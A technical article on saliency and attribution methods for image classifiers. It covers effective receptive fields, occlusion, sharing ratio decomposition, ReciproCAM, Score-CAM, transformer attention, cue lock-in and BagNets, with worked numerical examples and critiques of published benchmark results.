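After three layers, 7 of the 27 paths start at the central pixel and 1 starts at each end pixel. In two dimensions the counts multiply, so the central pixel has 49 paths and a corner pixel has 1.

Each path is a series of n small sideways steps, and adding up many independent steps gives an approximately Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. Its standard deviation is

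σ = √(n(k² − 1)/12),

while the full receptive field is n(k − 1) + 1 pixels wide. With k = 3, a network of 20 layers has σ = 3.7 and a field of 41 pixels. At 80 layers, σ is 7.3 and the field is 161 pixels. Quadrupling the depth doubles the width of the influential area but nearly quadruples the receptive field, so the influential share of the width roughly halves.

Real networks have unequal weights and nonlinear units, but Luo and colleagues show that the same argument holds on average for random weights. They extend it to ReLU units by assuming that whether a unit is active is independent of the weights and of the gradients arriving from above, which isn't strictly true. In simulations, the effective field grew as depth to the power 0.56, close to the predicted 0.5. Strides enlarge the effective field, and skip connections shrink it.

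To measure the effective field of a real network, they set the gradient to 1 at the central position of the output map and 0 everywhere else, then backpropagated it to the pixels. One of their networks, which labelled every part of a street scene, had a receptive field of 505 pixels. Its effective field was about 100 pixels across before training and nearly 150 afterwards. A circle 150 pixels across covers about 7% of the full field. A second network, which classified 32-pixel images with 89% accuracy, had a receptive field of 74 pixels, but its effective field still didn't fill the image.

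Training enlarged the effective field considerably in both networks, so the path-counting argument describes untrained networks better than trained ones. The measurement also captures only the effect of very small changes to pixel values, so, like any gradient map, it misses pixels whose influence has saturated.

### Measuring the field by covering pixels

Occlusion avoids this problem by making larger changes. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, applied it to individual channels of a feature map instead of the classifier's output. For each channel they:

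1. Selected the photographs that activated the channel most strongly, from a set of 200,000.
2. Covered each photograph with a random patch of 11 by 11 pixels, moving it 3 pixels at a time, which gave about 5,000 altered copies.
3. Recorded how much each patch changed the channel's activation, producing a discrepancy map.
4. Shifted each map so that the position with the strongest activation was at the centre, then averaged the maps.

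They used two networks with AlexNet's design, one trained to recognise scenes and the other to recognise objects. The table gives the width of the field in the scene network. The last column gives the square of the ratio of the two widths.

| Layer | Receptive field from the architecture | Measured width | Measured share of the area |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First pooling layer | 19 | 17.8 | 88% |
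| Second pooling layer | 67 | 37.4 | 31% |
| Third convolution | 99 | 52.1 | 28% |
| Fourth convolution | 131 | 60.0 | 21% |
| Last pooling layer | 195 | 72.0 | 14% |

The object network gave almost the same widths, with 70.3 pixels at the last pooling layer. The effective field therefore seems to depend more on the design than on what the network learned to recognise, although the reported spread at that layer was about 20 pixels in both networks.

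These results support the path-counting argument with a different kind of measurement and show that upsampling misplaces evidence even in a fairly shallow network. Positions in AlexNet's last pooling layer are 32 pixels apart, so a field 72 pixels wide extends well into the neighbouring cells on every side.

The measured widths are approximate, because an 11-pixel patch blurs the edge of the field and the result depends on how large a change counts as important. Averaging also removes details specific to one photograph, so if a channel responds to a dog's ear in one picture and to its whole head in another, the average field doesn't describe either response.

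The procedure can cover a whole layer at once. The algorithm in *Context-Aware Single-Shot Detector* (2017) adds up the absolute changes in every channel each time it moves the patch. To save time, it skips a margin half a receptive field wide along the image's edges. For the last layer of ResNet-50, this would leave nothing to test in a 224-pixel image, because half the receptive field is wider than the image.

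The test image also affects how reliable the measurement is. In *Mapping Visual Receptive Fields in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Fu (2023) tested AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-18 with the simple bars that neuroscientists use to map receptive fields in animals' visual systems. The results were unreliable beyond the early and middle layers, because bars don't activate the channels as strongly as natural images do. It is better to measure the effective field on photographs like those the classifier will receive.

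### How far a position reaches in one photograph

Zhang and Günther (2026), in *FAME*, looked for the pixels that influence a particular position in a particular image. Their method, Feature Activation Map Explanation, changes the photograph until that position is as close to inactive as possible. If a_k is the vector of channel values at position k, the method repeatedly updates the image x by

x ← x − η g / max|g|,

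where g is the gradient of the sum of the absolute values in a_k. Dividing by the largest gradient value means that the most sensitive colour value always changes by η, which is one brightness level out of 255. After 500 steps, the absolute difference between the altered and the original image shows which pixels had to change. The software converts this difference to greyscale, blurs it slightly and scales its maximum to 1.

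When ResNet-101 was given a photograph of a bear, some feature-map positions depended mainly on a small part, such as the head or an ear, while others depended on large areas of the body and background. In face-recognition networks, positions in the shallowest network mostly corresponded to the pixels beneath them. In two deeper networks, positions along the top of the grid depended on the middle of the face.

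The researchers conclude that stretching a feature map over the image is unreliable, at least for deep networks. Their examples clearly contradict the assumption that each position depends only on the pixels beneath it. But the examples are pictures, and the researchers don't report how far away the pixels that influence a position are on average, or how often its main evidence lies elsewhere. The face networks may also be a special case. They give every position its own weights in the head, so nothing in the head requires the top row of the feature map to represent the top of the image. Many classifiers average over all the positions instead.

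The method may also exaggerate the size of the area that the position depends on. It searches for the pixel changes that most suppress the position's activation, and these changes can become large over 500 steps. Like an unrestricted mask search, it can suppress the activation by changing pixels that had little to do with it originally. Since the software scales each map separately, a weak overall response can look as strong as a concentrated one.

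FAME can also skip the feature map and lower the class logit directly. On 5,000 ImageNet photographs, Zhang and Günther removed the highest-ranked pixels and scored how much the classifier's performance fell. With 10% of the pixels removed, FAME scored 0.425 and Grad-CAM 0.267 (higher is better). With 50% removed, Grad-CAM was slightly ahead, with 2.256 against 2.167. In Samek and colleagues' test, integrated gradients also started strongly and then weakened, and the two results may have the same cause.

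### Tracing one image back through the layers

*Respect the Model* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2024) introduces sharing ratio decomposition (SRD), which runs the network once on the unchanged photograph. SRD divides the vector at each position among the positions in the layer below that produced it, and repeats this down to the pixels. The result is a score for how much each pixel contributed to one position in one image. *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (Kim, Han and Kwak, 2026) calls these scores an instance-specific effective receptive field.

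Let v_j be the vector at position j before the nonlinear function acts on it. A convolution adds up contributions from the positions in its window, so

v_j = Σ_i c_ij,

where c_ij is the part that comes from position i. SRD calculates c_ij by multiplying the vector at i by the relevant weights and adding a share of the bias in proportion to that vector's length. The sharing ratio is

μ_ij = (c_ij · v_j) / ‖v_j‖²,

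where the dot stands for the inner product. A contribution gets a high ratio if it is large and points in the same direction as the total. The ratios for each j add up to 1 because the contributions add up to v_j.

Suppose v_j = (3, 4), with a squared length of 25, and three positions contribute to it.

| Position | Contribution | Inner product with (3, 4) | Sharing ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
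| A | (5, 2) | 23 | 0.92 |
| B | (0, 3) | 12 | 0.48 |
| C | (−2, −1) | −10 | −0.40 |

Position C worked against the result and gets a negative ratio. The method then combines the fields of the three positions:

F(v_j) = Σ_i μ_ij F(v_i).

Here F is the map of pixel scores for a position, and the recursion starts by giving each pixel a score of 1 for itself. If a pixel has a score of 0.5 in A's map, 0.25 in B's and 0 in C's, its score for v_j is 0.92 × 0.5 + 0.48 × 0.25 = 0.58. For max pooling, SRD credits each channel to the position that supplied the maximum. Where a skip connection joins the main path, SRD adds the contributions from both.

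SRD resembles layer-wise relevance propagation, but it divides credit between whole positions instead of individual units. It also uses values before the nonlinear function, because a ReLU output of 0 doesn't show what switched the unit off. To show that inactive units matter, Han and colleagues recorded which units in ResNet-50 were on or off for each test image. They then gave the network a blank image and forced its units into the recorded pattern. The network still predicted the original image's class correctly 56.9% of the time, compared with 74.4% normally. The pattern therefore contains a lot of information about the class, but this doesn't establish that the sharing ratio divides the credit correctly.

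### From positions to a class

The recursion explains the vector at a position and doesn't involve the class. To produce a class map, SRD weights every position in the last layer, using a version of Grad-CAM's weighting with two changes. Let A_ik be the value of channel k at position i, and let α_k be the gradient of the class's logit with respect to that channel, averaged over all positions. Position i gets the score Σ_k α_k A_ik. SRD subtracts the average of this score over all classes and replaces negative results with 0 to get the position's weight. The class map is the sum of the positions' pixel maps, each multiplied by its weight.

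SRD therefore replaces upsampling, but it still uses gradients to estimate which positions matter. If the wrong position has a high weight, tracing it accurately to its pixels won't correct the mistake and will make it look more precise.

The sharing ratio measures what contributed to the vector as a whole, but the class may depend on only a small part of it. Suppose v_j = (10, 1), where one region contributed (10, 0) and another contributed (0, 1). The ratios are 0.99 and 0.01. If the head uses only the second channel for this class, all the evidence came from the second region, but the map attributes almost all of it to the first. Kim and colleagues' general definition applies to any single number computed from the features, so one could trace the position's contribution to the logit instead of its whole vector, although this would require a separate trace for each class.

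### How well the decomposition performed

Han and colleagues tested SRD on 752 ImageNet photographs. They measured fidelity by setting 200 random pixels to zero and correlating the resulting drop in the logit with the total score of those pixels. They measured stability as the largest change in the map relative to the amount of noise added to the image, so lower values are better.

| Method | Grid | Fidelity, VGG-16 | Fidelity, ResNet-50 | Stability, VGG-16 | Stability, ResNet-50 |
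| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain gradient | 224 × 224 | 0.093 | 0.063 | 0.181 | 0.172 |
| Guided backpropagation | 224 × 224 | 0.022 | 0.022 | 0.100 | 0.112 |
| Grad-CAM | 7 × 7 | 0.175 | 0.128 | 0.583 | 0.757 |
| SRD | 7 × 7 | 0.179 | 0.130 | 0.595 | 0.600 |
| SRD | 28 × 28 | 0.206 | 0.142 | 0.406 | 0.375 |
| SRD | 224 × 224 | 0.069 | 0.082 | 0.099 | 0.104 |

The 28 by 28 version had the highest fidelity of all the methods tested, but its lead over Grad-CAM was small and every correlation was weak. On VGG-16, tracing the scores all the way to the pixels lowered fidelity to less than half of Grad-CAM's. Errors may build up in the earliest layers, or the test may favour smooth maps, which is plausible because every coarse map scored at least as high as every pixel-level map. In either case, this test provides little support for the fine detail in the full-resolution maps.

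The stability results have a similar problem. Guided backpropagation did almost as well as full-resolution SRD, although its maps partly reconstruct the photograph regardless of what the classifier decides. Both methods produce sparse maps, with most of the score on a few pixels. The software scales each map's maximum to 1 and then measures the total change, so a sparse map has less that can change.

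SRD also placed more of its score inside the object's outline. On ResNet-50 the share was 0.424 for Grad-CAM, 0.544 for SRD at 7 by 7 and 0.579 for SRD at 28 by 28. Most of the gain appeared on the coarsest grid, so it probably came from the adjusted class weights and not from the tracing. On VGG-16, by contrast, SRD did no better than Grad-CAM at 7 by 7, but its share rose from 0.424 to 0.566 on the finer grid.

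Another experiment tested whether someone could deliberately falsify the maps. On 100 pairs of photographs, the researchers changed each colour value by at most 8 levels out of 255, trying to make one photograph's map resemble the other's while keeping VGG-16's logits almost the same. SRD's maps changed less than those of the five other pixel-level methods they attacked, including integrated gradients.

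But the researchers set all the class weights to 1 here to exclude the influence of the borrowed step. The result is good evidence that the tracing is robust, but it doesn't show whether the complete class map is robust too, since an attacker could also target the gradients used to compute the weights.

### What attention does to locality

All of this arithmetic relies on each layer combining only nearby positions. A vision transformer represents every image patch by a vector called a token, and its attention layers combine tokens from anywhere in the image. In simplified form, the output for token i is

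Σ_j a_ij V x_j,

where x_j is the vector of token j, V is a learned matrix and the weights a_ij add up to 1. The network calculates these weights from the contents of the tokens, and softmax makes all of them positive. In a standard vision transformer, every token can therefore depend on the whole image after a single attention layer. Some designs, such as Swin, restrict attention to small windows, so their early layers still have a limited receptive field.

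We can also infer little about a token's effective field from the architecture. A convolution applies the same weights to the same neighbours in every image, but attention weights change with the image, so a token might draw mainly on its own patch in one photograph and on the opposite corner in the next. A skip connection carries each token's own vector past the attention layer, which preserves some link to its patch, but later layers can overwrite that information.

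Kim and colleagues found that features in CLIP's image encoder, a large vision transformer, can be active in one part of an image while the evidence for them lies in another. They identified these features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite each token as a combination of a few recurring features. A feature they labelled "despair" was most active on an irrelevant patch of background, but when they traced it back to the input, they found the evidence on some spilled pills elsewhere in the picture. Another feature was active at apparently arbitrary places, but its evidence was three round objects in one photograph, two dogs and a person in another, and the digit 3 on a ball in a third.

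The researchers chose these examples to illustrate the problem, so they don't show how common it is. The researchers also ran an insertion test, which measured how quickly each feature's activation recovered as patches were added to a blank image. Patches ranked by tracing generally restored the activation faster than patches ranked by where the feature was active. This is better evidence that a token's location is a poor guide to what it depends on, although a mostly blank image is an unusual input for any network.

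To trace a feature-map position back to pixels, Kim and colleagues used SRD only on convolutional networks, so its good results on ResNet-50 and VGG-16 don't apply to transformers. On transformers they used AttnLRP, the version of relevance propagation that did well in the comparison of gradient methods. AttnLRP gave the best results in the insertion test, followed by integrated gradients.

Many vision transformers also have a class token, an extra vector that collects information from the patch tokens but doesn't correspond to any location in the image. The classification head usually takes only this token as input, so blanking a patch token after the last attention layer doesn't change the label, however important that patch was earlier.

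## Perturbing feature-map positions and mapping the result to the image

Sharing ratio decomposition traces positions to pixels but still uses gradients to determine which positions matter to the class. A more direct test is to change the feature map, run the head again and record how the class score changes. ReciproCAM (Byun and Lee, 2023) does this by keeping only one position at a time. The "CAM" in its name stands for class activation mapping, an older method that computes position scores directly from the network's weights.

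### The ReciproCAM procedure

1. Choose a layer and split the network there into a front part f and a head g.
2. Run f once on the image I. This gives a feature map with N positions and many channels at each.
3. For each position n, make a mask M_n that is 1 at that position and 0 at all the others, and multiply every channel by it.
4. Run only the head on each masked map and record the probability of class c: y_n = softmax(g(f(I) ⊙ M_n))_c, where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry.
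5. Rescale the results so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1: S_n = (y_n − min y)/(max y − min y).
6. Put each S_n at its position in the grid and enlarge the grid to the size of the image.

At the last stage of ResNet-50, this takes one run of the front part and 49 runs of a very small head. The method needs access to an internal layer but computes no gradients, so it also works in deployment formats such as ONNX and OpenVINO, where users often can't run a backward pass.

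The rescaling in step 5 removes all information about the absolute size of the scores. Suppose the head averages the 49 positions, the kept position has 20 units of evidence for the class, and the other 999 classes have logits of 0. The class's logit is then 20/49, or 0.41, and its probability is 0.0015. A position with no evidence gives a probability of 0.0010. After rescaling, these two positions score 1 and 0, as they would if the probabilities had been 0.95 and 0.05. The values of y_n, or better still the logits, are worth saving before rescaling.

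### What perturbation adds to CAM

ResNet-50's head averages each channel over the grid and then applies one linear layer. For this kind of head, we can work out the result of any perturbation without running it. Let A_ik be the value of channel k at position i, and let w_k be the weight that connects channel k to the class. The logit is

S = b + (1/N) Σ_i e_i, where e_i = Σ_k w_k A_ik.

CAM uses e_i as the score of position i. Setting that position to zero removes e_i from the sum, so the logit falls by e_i/N. Keeping only that position gives a logit of b + e_i/N. Positions do not interact, so removing a group of them lowers the logit by the sum of their separate effects. The gradient of S with respect to A_ik is w_k/N at every position, so Grad-CAM's score for position i is also e_i/N before it replaces negative values with 0.

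With this head, perturbing positions and reading the logit gives no information beyond what CAM gives. Byun and Lee nevertheless tested ReciproCAM on the last block of ResNets, which have this kind of head. Any difference between its maps and CAM's there must come from the softmax, the rescaling or other software details.

Perturbation becomes useful when the head treats positions differently or combines them nonlinearly. VGG-16 has fully connected layers after its last feature map, with separate weights for each position. Suppose a head has one channel and two positions, each with a value of 1, and the logit is 3 times the left value minus the right one, or 2. Grad-CAM averages the two gradients, 3 and −1, and gives both positions a score of 1. Keeping only the left position gives a logit of 3 and keeping only the right gives −1, which shows that the right position counts against the class.

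Splitting a ResNet at an earlier layer also leaves a nonlinear head, because the head then contains further convolutions. Keeping and removing positions can then give different results, as they did for regions in the min(1, a + b) and a × b examples. ReciproCAM measures only the effect of keeping positions, so it finds redundant evidence but misses evidence that works only in combination. Running the head N more times, removing one position each time, would show where the two measurements disagree.

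### How softmax can reorder the positions

ReciproCAM records probabilities, and a probability also depends on the other classes. The table shows four positions in a classifier with two classes.

| Position kept | Logit of the class | Logit of its rival | Probability of the class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2 | 3 | 0.27 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0.73 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| D | −1 | −3 | 0.88 |

Position A has the most evidence for the class but gets the lowest probability, because it has even more evidence for the rival class. Position D ranks first although it lowers the class's logit. This ranking is reasonable for explaining why the classifier chose one class over the other, but it would mislead someone looking for the evidence for the class itself.

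Reordering is less of a problem when there are many classes. If the same four positions belong to a 1,000-class network in which the other 998 logits are 0, the probabilities are 0.0072, 0.0027, 0.0010 and 0.0004, and their order matches that of the class's logits again. Averaging also keeps the logits small when only one position remains, and for small logits the probability is approximately (1 + z_c − z̄)/C, where z_c is the class's logit, z̄ is the average logit and C is the number of classes. On ImageNet, ReciproCAM should therefore rank a ResNet's positions almost as CAM does after subtracting the average over all classes. The risk of reordering is greater in a medical classifier that chooses between "healthy" and "diseased".

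### Perturbing channels instead

Two related methods perturb channels and weight each channel's map by the result. Ablation-CAM, which Byun and Lee credit to Desai and Ramaswamy, sets one whole channel to zero, runs the head and records how much the class score falls. This avoids gradient saturation but, like occluding one region at a time, misses redundant evidence.

The result also depends on how the method converts the drop into a channel weight. In a network with average pooling and a linear layer, removing channel k lowers the logit by w_k times the channel's average value. If two channels both have a weight of 1 and their average values are 4 and 1, the drops are 4 and 1. Using these drops as channel weights makes one unit of activity in the first channel count four times as much as one unit in the second, although a unit in either channel contributes equally to the logit. Dividing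 each drop by the channel's average value gives both channels a weight of 1 and reproduces CAM.

Score-CAM goes back to the image. Wang, Wang and colleagues, in *Score-CAM*, enlarge each channel's map to image size, rescale it to run from 0 to 1 and multiply the photograph by it. They run the whole network on the result, and the channel's weight α_k is the increase in the class score over a blank image. The score of position i is

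ReLU(Σ_k α_k A_ik).

The last stage of ResNet-50 has 2,048 channels, so a map requires 2,048 runs of the full network, compared with 49 runs of the head for ReciproCAM. The advantage is that the head always receives a feature map that the network computed from an image, although that image is a dimmed and partly blackened photograph, which is still an unusual input.

Wang and colleagues defend their approach with an example in which Grad-CAM's weights appear to be wrong. They took three channels with weights of 0.035, 0.027 and 0.021 and used each one to mask the photograph. The channel with the largest weight, which highlighted an animal's head, raised the class score the least. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a channel's contribution to the logit depends on its weight multiplied by its activity, so a large weight doesn't imply a large contribution. The test also assumes that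 a channel depends on the pixels beneath its active positions, which the receptive-field measurements contradict.

The choice between logits and probabilities also affected how well Score-CAM separated two classes. In a photograph of a dog and a cat, the map for "tiger cat" highlighted both animals when the weights came from logits, but only the cat when they came from softmax values. However, the Score-CAM paper describes the softmax in two ways. The text applies it to the network's output, across classes, while the pseudocode applies it across channels, to each channel's increase in the logit. The second version makes every weight positive. If three channels change the logit by 2, 0 and −2, their weights are 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, so even the channel that lowered the class score adds a little to the map. Anyone comparing two implementations of Score-CAM should check which softmax each one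 uses.

### How ReciproCAM scored

Byun and Lee evaluated ReciproCAM on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images with a measure called ADCC, which combines three properties of a map. Average drop is the percentage by which the class probability falls when the map masks the image. Coherency is the similarity between the map and a new map computed from the masked image. Complexity is the map's average brightness. With all three expressed as fractions,

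ADCC = 3 / [1/coherency + 1/(1 − complexity) + 1/(1 − average drop)].

The table shows the result multiplied by 100, and higher values are better. Byun and Lee ran only their own method and copied the other scores from Poppi and colleagues, who proposed ADCC.

| Network | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ | Score-CAM | ReciproCAM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG-16 | 53.52 | 75.65 | 81.66 | 80.27 |
| ResNet-18 | 69.98 | 74.24 | 77.30 | 79.08 |
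| ResNet-50 | 75.27 | 75.86 | 78.14 | 80.84 |
| ResNet-101 | 76.40 | 76.34 | 78.55 | 81.38 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 76.09 | 73.16 | 75.38 | 79.10 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 77.62 | 74.61 | 75.60 | 80.74 |

ReciproCAM had the best score on every network except VGG-16. According to the abstract, it led Score-CAM by 1.78 to 3.72 points, but its lead on ResNeXt-101 was 5.14 points.

ReciproCAM has a higher ADCC than Score-CAM on the ResNets and ResNeXts because its maps are darker, which lowers their complexity. On ResNet-50, ReciproCAM had lower complexity (32.90 against 42.05), but Score-CAM had a smaller average drop (8.61% against 15.69%) and slightly higher coherency. If ReciproCAM's complexity had been 42.05, its ADCC would have been 76.0, below Score-CAM's. A reader who cares more about preserving the class probability than about a compact map could reasonably prefer Score-CAM.

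On ResNet-50, ReciproCAM's average drop was less than half of Grad-CAM's 32.99%, even though the two methods should rank a ResNet's positions almost identically. ReciproCAM's rescaling may explain the difference. If three positions have scores of 4, 0 and −4, Grad-CAM replaces the negative score with 0 and displays 1, 0 and 0. ReciproCAM would rescale the same scores to 1, 0.5 and 0. The neutral position is then half bright, so the map keeps more of the image and the class probability falls less. ReciproCAM's higher complexity (32.90 against 22.24) also fits this explanation.

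On VGG-16, ReciproCAM beat Grad-CAM by almost 27 points, compared with 3 to 9 points on the other networks. VGG-16 is also the only one of the six whose head has separate weights for each position, which is where averaging gradients hurts Grad-CAM most. This is the best evidence in the table that perturbing positions helps, although Grad-CAM++, which uses no perturbation, also did far better than Grad-CAM on VGG-16.

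Individual images are weaker evidence for comparing the methods. Byun and Lee reran one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a photograph of a kite (the bird of prey) and a pigeon, which ResNet-50 labels "kite" with 97% confidence. ReciproCAM highlighted only the kite, while Score-CAM highlighted both birds. Wang and colleagues had presented this behaviour of Score-CAM as a strength, but Byun and Lee consider it a flaw because the network should have little confidence that the pigeon is a kite. Classifying a separate crop of each bird would have been a better way to decide between these views.

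### A nearly empty feature map

Keeping one position sets the other 48 to zero, and the head almost never received such a map in training. Covering part of an image with a grey square causes the same problem. Even a photograph of a blank wall doesn't produce a map of zeros, so zero isn't a neutral value here, although a ReLU channel outputs zero when it detects nothing.

A keep-only map is reliable when the head only averages and applies a linear layer, because each position then has the same effect on the logit whatever surrounds it. With a nonlinear head, the map can miss positions that contribute. Suppose ten positions each supply 0.5 units of evidence, and the head outputs ReLU(total − 2). The full map gives 5 − 2 = 3, but any one position alone gives ReLU(0.5 − 2) = 0, so the keep-only map is blank. Removing any one position lowers the output from 3 to 2.5, which correctly shows that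 all ten contribute.

Byun and Lee also tried keeping a 3 by 3 group of positions, with weights that decreased away from the centre. ADCC rose only from 80.84 to 80.97 on ResNet-50 and from 81.38 to 81.54 on ResNet-101. They conclude that a single position represents its receptive area accurately. But with an average-pooling head, keeping a weighted group gives a blurred version of the single-position logit map. The scores would probably have been similar whichever pixels each position depended on, so this test can't support the conclusion.

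The same comparison is more informative for transformers, whose attention layers make the head nonlinear. In *ViT-ReciproCAM*, Byun and Lee (2023) split the network at the start of the last transformer block, after its first normalisation step. They keep the class token and either one patch token or a weighted 3 by 3 group of patch tokens, then run the rest of the network. With 16-pixel patches, there are 196 patch tokens and so 196 masks. They compared the results with Relevance, a method that combines gradients with relevance propagation through the attention layers.

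| Method | ADCC, DeiT-Base | ADCC, DeiT-Small | Average drop, DeiT-Base | Complexity, DeiT-Base |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relevance | 64.53 | 64.54 | 55.31 | 13.17 |
| One token | 59.03 | 58.58 | 33.57 | 53.54 |
| 3 by 3 tokens | 69.11 | 70.34 | 25.82 | 46.35 |

The direct equivalent of ReciproCAM scored worse than Relevance on both networks, and only the 3 by 3 version did better. A plausible reason is that blank tokens still take part in the softmax that sets the attention weights, which dilutes the attention on useful patches. Suppose the class token gives each useful patch an attention score of 3 and every other token a score of 0. Among 197 tokens, a single useful patch would get e³/(e³ + 196), or 9%, of the attention, while nine at full strength would get 49% together. Deleting the unwanted tokens, as Jain and colleagues did with patches at the input, would avoid this dilution.

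The class token creates another difficulty because, by the last block, it already contains information from the whole image. When Byun and Lee blanked it as well, the single-token version gained 8.02 points on DeiT-Base but lost 10.55 on DeiT-Small and 3.18 on the still smaller DeiT-Tiny. The 3 by 3 version changed by less than 1 point on all three. They recommend keeping the class token for stability. Even so, the masks can only show what the class token collects from the patches in the final attention layer. Evidence it collected in earlier blocks isn't attributed to any patch, so a patch that supplied much of the evidence can still get a low score.

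### Enlarging the grid

In its final step, ReciproCAM enlarges the score map, placing each position's score over the pixels beneath it. Byun and Lee describe the kept position as corresponding to a region given by its receptive field, but the enlargement does not account for this region, which is the whole image at the last stage of ResNet-50. A position's score can therefore be correct but placed on the wrong pixels. CAM, Grad-CAM, Ablation-CAM and Score-CAM share this weakness, and their maps can even highlight pixels that the network cannot use.

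With an average-pooling head, a user can check how far the assumption fails by covering the 32 by 32 pixels beneath one position, running the network again and recomputing e_j for every position j. The total drop in the logit is (1/N) Σ_j (e_j − e_j′), where e_j′ is the new value. If most of the drop comes from the covered position, enlarging the grid is reasonable there. If only 0.8 of a 2.5 drop comes from that position, the map puts the other 1.7 in the wrong place. The fill value can affect the result, as in any occlusion test.

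A more thorough solution replaces each enlarged cell with a pixel map for its position, from sharing ratio decomposition or FAME, and sums the maps, weighted by the keep-only scores. Splitting the network earlier also ties each position to a smaller region of the image. At the second stage of ResNet-50, that region is a square at most 99 pixels wide. But that stage has 784 positions, so keeping only one leaves an even emptier map, which increases the error caused by making the later convolutions process an isolated point surrounded by zeros.

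*Understanding Convolutional Networks with APPLE* (Konam, Quah and colleagues, 2017) uses early layers for this reason, specifically the fifth to seventh convolutional layers of VGG-16, where the receptive field is 24 to 40 pixels wide. Patches from the first layers were too small to recognise, and patches from the last ones covered most of the image. APPLE selects the five most important neurons in each of the three layers and traces each one back to an image patch with a deconvolutional network. A separate classifier, trained on about 80 hand-cropped examples of each body part, then labels the patch as an eye, ear, nose, paw or fur.

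On 360 photographs of polar bears, dogs and people, 91–93% of the selected patches contained part of the animal or person, compared with 54% for randomly chosen neurons. Selection made much less difference to label accuracy. The best selection rule gave the correct label for 69.7% of patches and the other three for 61–64%, compared with 61.4% for random patches, a figure raised by the "none" label for background.

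APPLE's measure of importance is also wrong for explaining a decision, because its four rules rank neurons by the sum or variance of nearby activations or of outgoing weights, without reference to the class. A highly active neuron may matter little to the decision. In Zeiler and Fergus's car example, the most active channel responded to text on the bodywork. Konam and colleagues themselves suggest blocking out the selected patches and measuring the change in the class score. Running the head with only the selected positions kept would provide another check, though the same caution about nearly empty maps applies.

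### Cues that persist after removal

Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, directly tested whether evidence stays at the positions above the pixels it came from, using pairs of images that differ in one cue. Waterbirds is a dataset of birds pasted onto photographs of land or water, and 95% of its training birds appear on the matching background. For this dataset, they kept each bird's pixels and swapped the background for the opposite type. For UrbanCars, they replaced the background or removed an object that usually appears with one type of car. They kept only pairs in which removing the cue lowered the predicted class's logit by at least 0.5.

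They ran both images through the network. At one layer at a time, they took the positions above the cue in the original image's feature map and replaced their values with those from the cue-free image. They then ran the remaining layers. This avoids the nearly empty map, because every value comes from a realistic image, although the combination of the two is still artificial. They measured how much of the cue's effect the replacement removed:

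W = (original logit − logit after replacement) / (original logit − cue-free logit).

Suppose the original logit is 5 and the cue-free logit is 3. If replacing the positions at an early layer gives 3.2, W is 0.9, and the cue's effect still depends almost entirely on those positions. If the same replacement at a late layer gives 4.7, W is 0.15, and most of the effect remains. Wang and Lu call this change "lock-in" when W is at most 0.2 for three layers in a row. They also measured locality, the share of the difference between the two feature maps that lies at the cue's own positions.

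| Dataset and network | Pairs with lock-in | Median depth of lock-in (0 = first layer tested, 1 = last) | Pairs in which locality fell first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 90.8% | 0.61 | 84.7% |
| Waterbirds, ViT-B/16 | 93.1% | 0.57 | 88.5% |
| UrbanCars, ResNet-50 | 86.2% | 0.66 | 79.6% |
| UrbanCars, ViT-B/16 | 89.4% | 0.62 | 82.9% |

In ResNet-50, a depth of 0.61 is around the tenth of 16 blocks, where the grid is still 14 by 14. ReciproCAM and related methods usually work at the last block. If the result holds, a map from that block can assign the background's influence to grid positions over the bird. Enlarging the map to image size then makes the classifier appear to rely on the bird.

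Several controls support the finding. Replacing the background with another of the same type, or replacing random positions, didn't reproduce the pattern. Enlarging the replaced area delayed lock-in but didn't eliminate it, even when the researchers based the area on the receptive field. They capped that area to leave at least 10% of positions untouched, since the full receptive field would have covered every position. Two ways of choosing the new background gave similar results on 2,312 pairs, with a rank correlation of 0.79 between lock-in depths.

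They also trained a module to reconstruct the cue-free values from the surrounding positions. On Waterbirds with ResNet-50, accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was 94.1% when the feature map was corrected before lock-in and 86.7% when it was corrected after. The researchers used the correct answers to choose the best layer on each side of lock-in, so these figures show that the boundary is meaningful, but they don't show what accuracy a user could achieve.

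I am cautious about the size of the effect, partly because the replacement in the transformer never includes the class token. If the head reads only that token, W is 0 after the last block, whatever the image contains. Some of the lock-in in ViT-B/16 may therefore reflect evidence moving into the class token, as it normally does.

The ResNet-50 result is more surprising. With its average-pooling head, W at the last block is the share of the total change in e_i that comes from the replaced positions. In Waterbirds, these include every cell that is at least a quarter background, which is usually most of the grid. For W to stay at 0.2 or below through the last block, the few remaining cells over the bird would have to account for at least 80% of the background's effect. This is possible because each of those cells can depend on the whole image, but it needs independent confirmation. Anyone with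 the paired images can check it using the CAM scores from two ordinary forward passes.

### BagNets

BagNets avoid both weak links by design. They modify ResNet-50 by replacing most of its 3 by 3 convolutions with 1 by 1 convolutions, which combine channels without looking at neighbouring positions. This limits the receptive field to 9, 17 or 33 pixels, depending on the version. The head averages the positions and applies a linear layer, so the logit is again

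S = b + (1/N) Σ_i e_i,

but now e_i depends only on a small, known patch of the image. The network in effect classifies every patch separately and averages the results. Changing any pixel outside a patch can't change that patch's score. Keeping a position, removing it and computing its Shapley value with a baseline of zero all give e_i/N as its contribution to the logit, so there is no need to run any perturbations at all.

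With positions 8 pixels apart and a 33-pixel receptive field, a 224-pixel image gives a 24 by 24 grid, and each position has its own exact score. Neighbouring patches overlap, so a typical pixel belongs to about 17 of them, and the scores don't show which pixels inside a patch mattered. Spreading each score evenly over its patch gives a readable map but blurs it by up to 33 pixels. This is still far more precise than what can be guaranteed with the last stage of ResNet-50.

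The design also limits how far a cue can spread. A patch that contains only bird can't carry evidence from the background, so the kind of persistence that Wang and Lu describe can occur only in patches that straddle the bird's outline. Covering a square p pixels wide can affect at most (p + r − 1)/s positions along each axis, rounded up, where r is the receptive field and s is the distance between positions. For a 32-pixel square and a 33-pixel field, that is 8 positions along each axis, or 64 of the 576. In ResNet-50, the same square can affect all 49.

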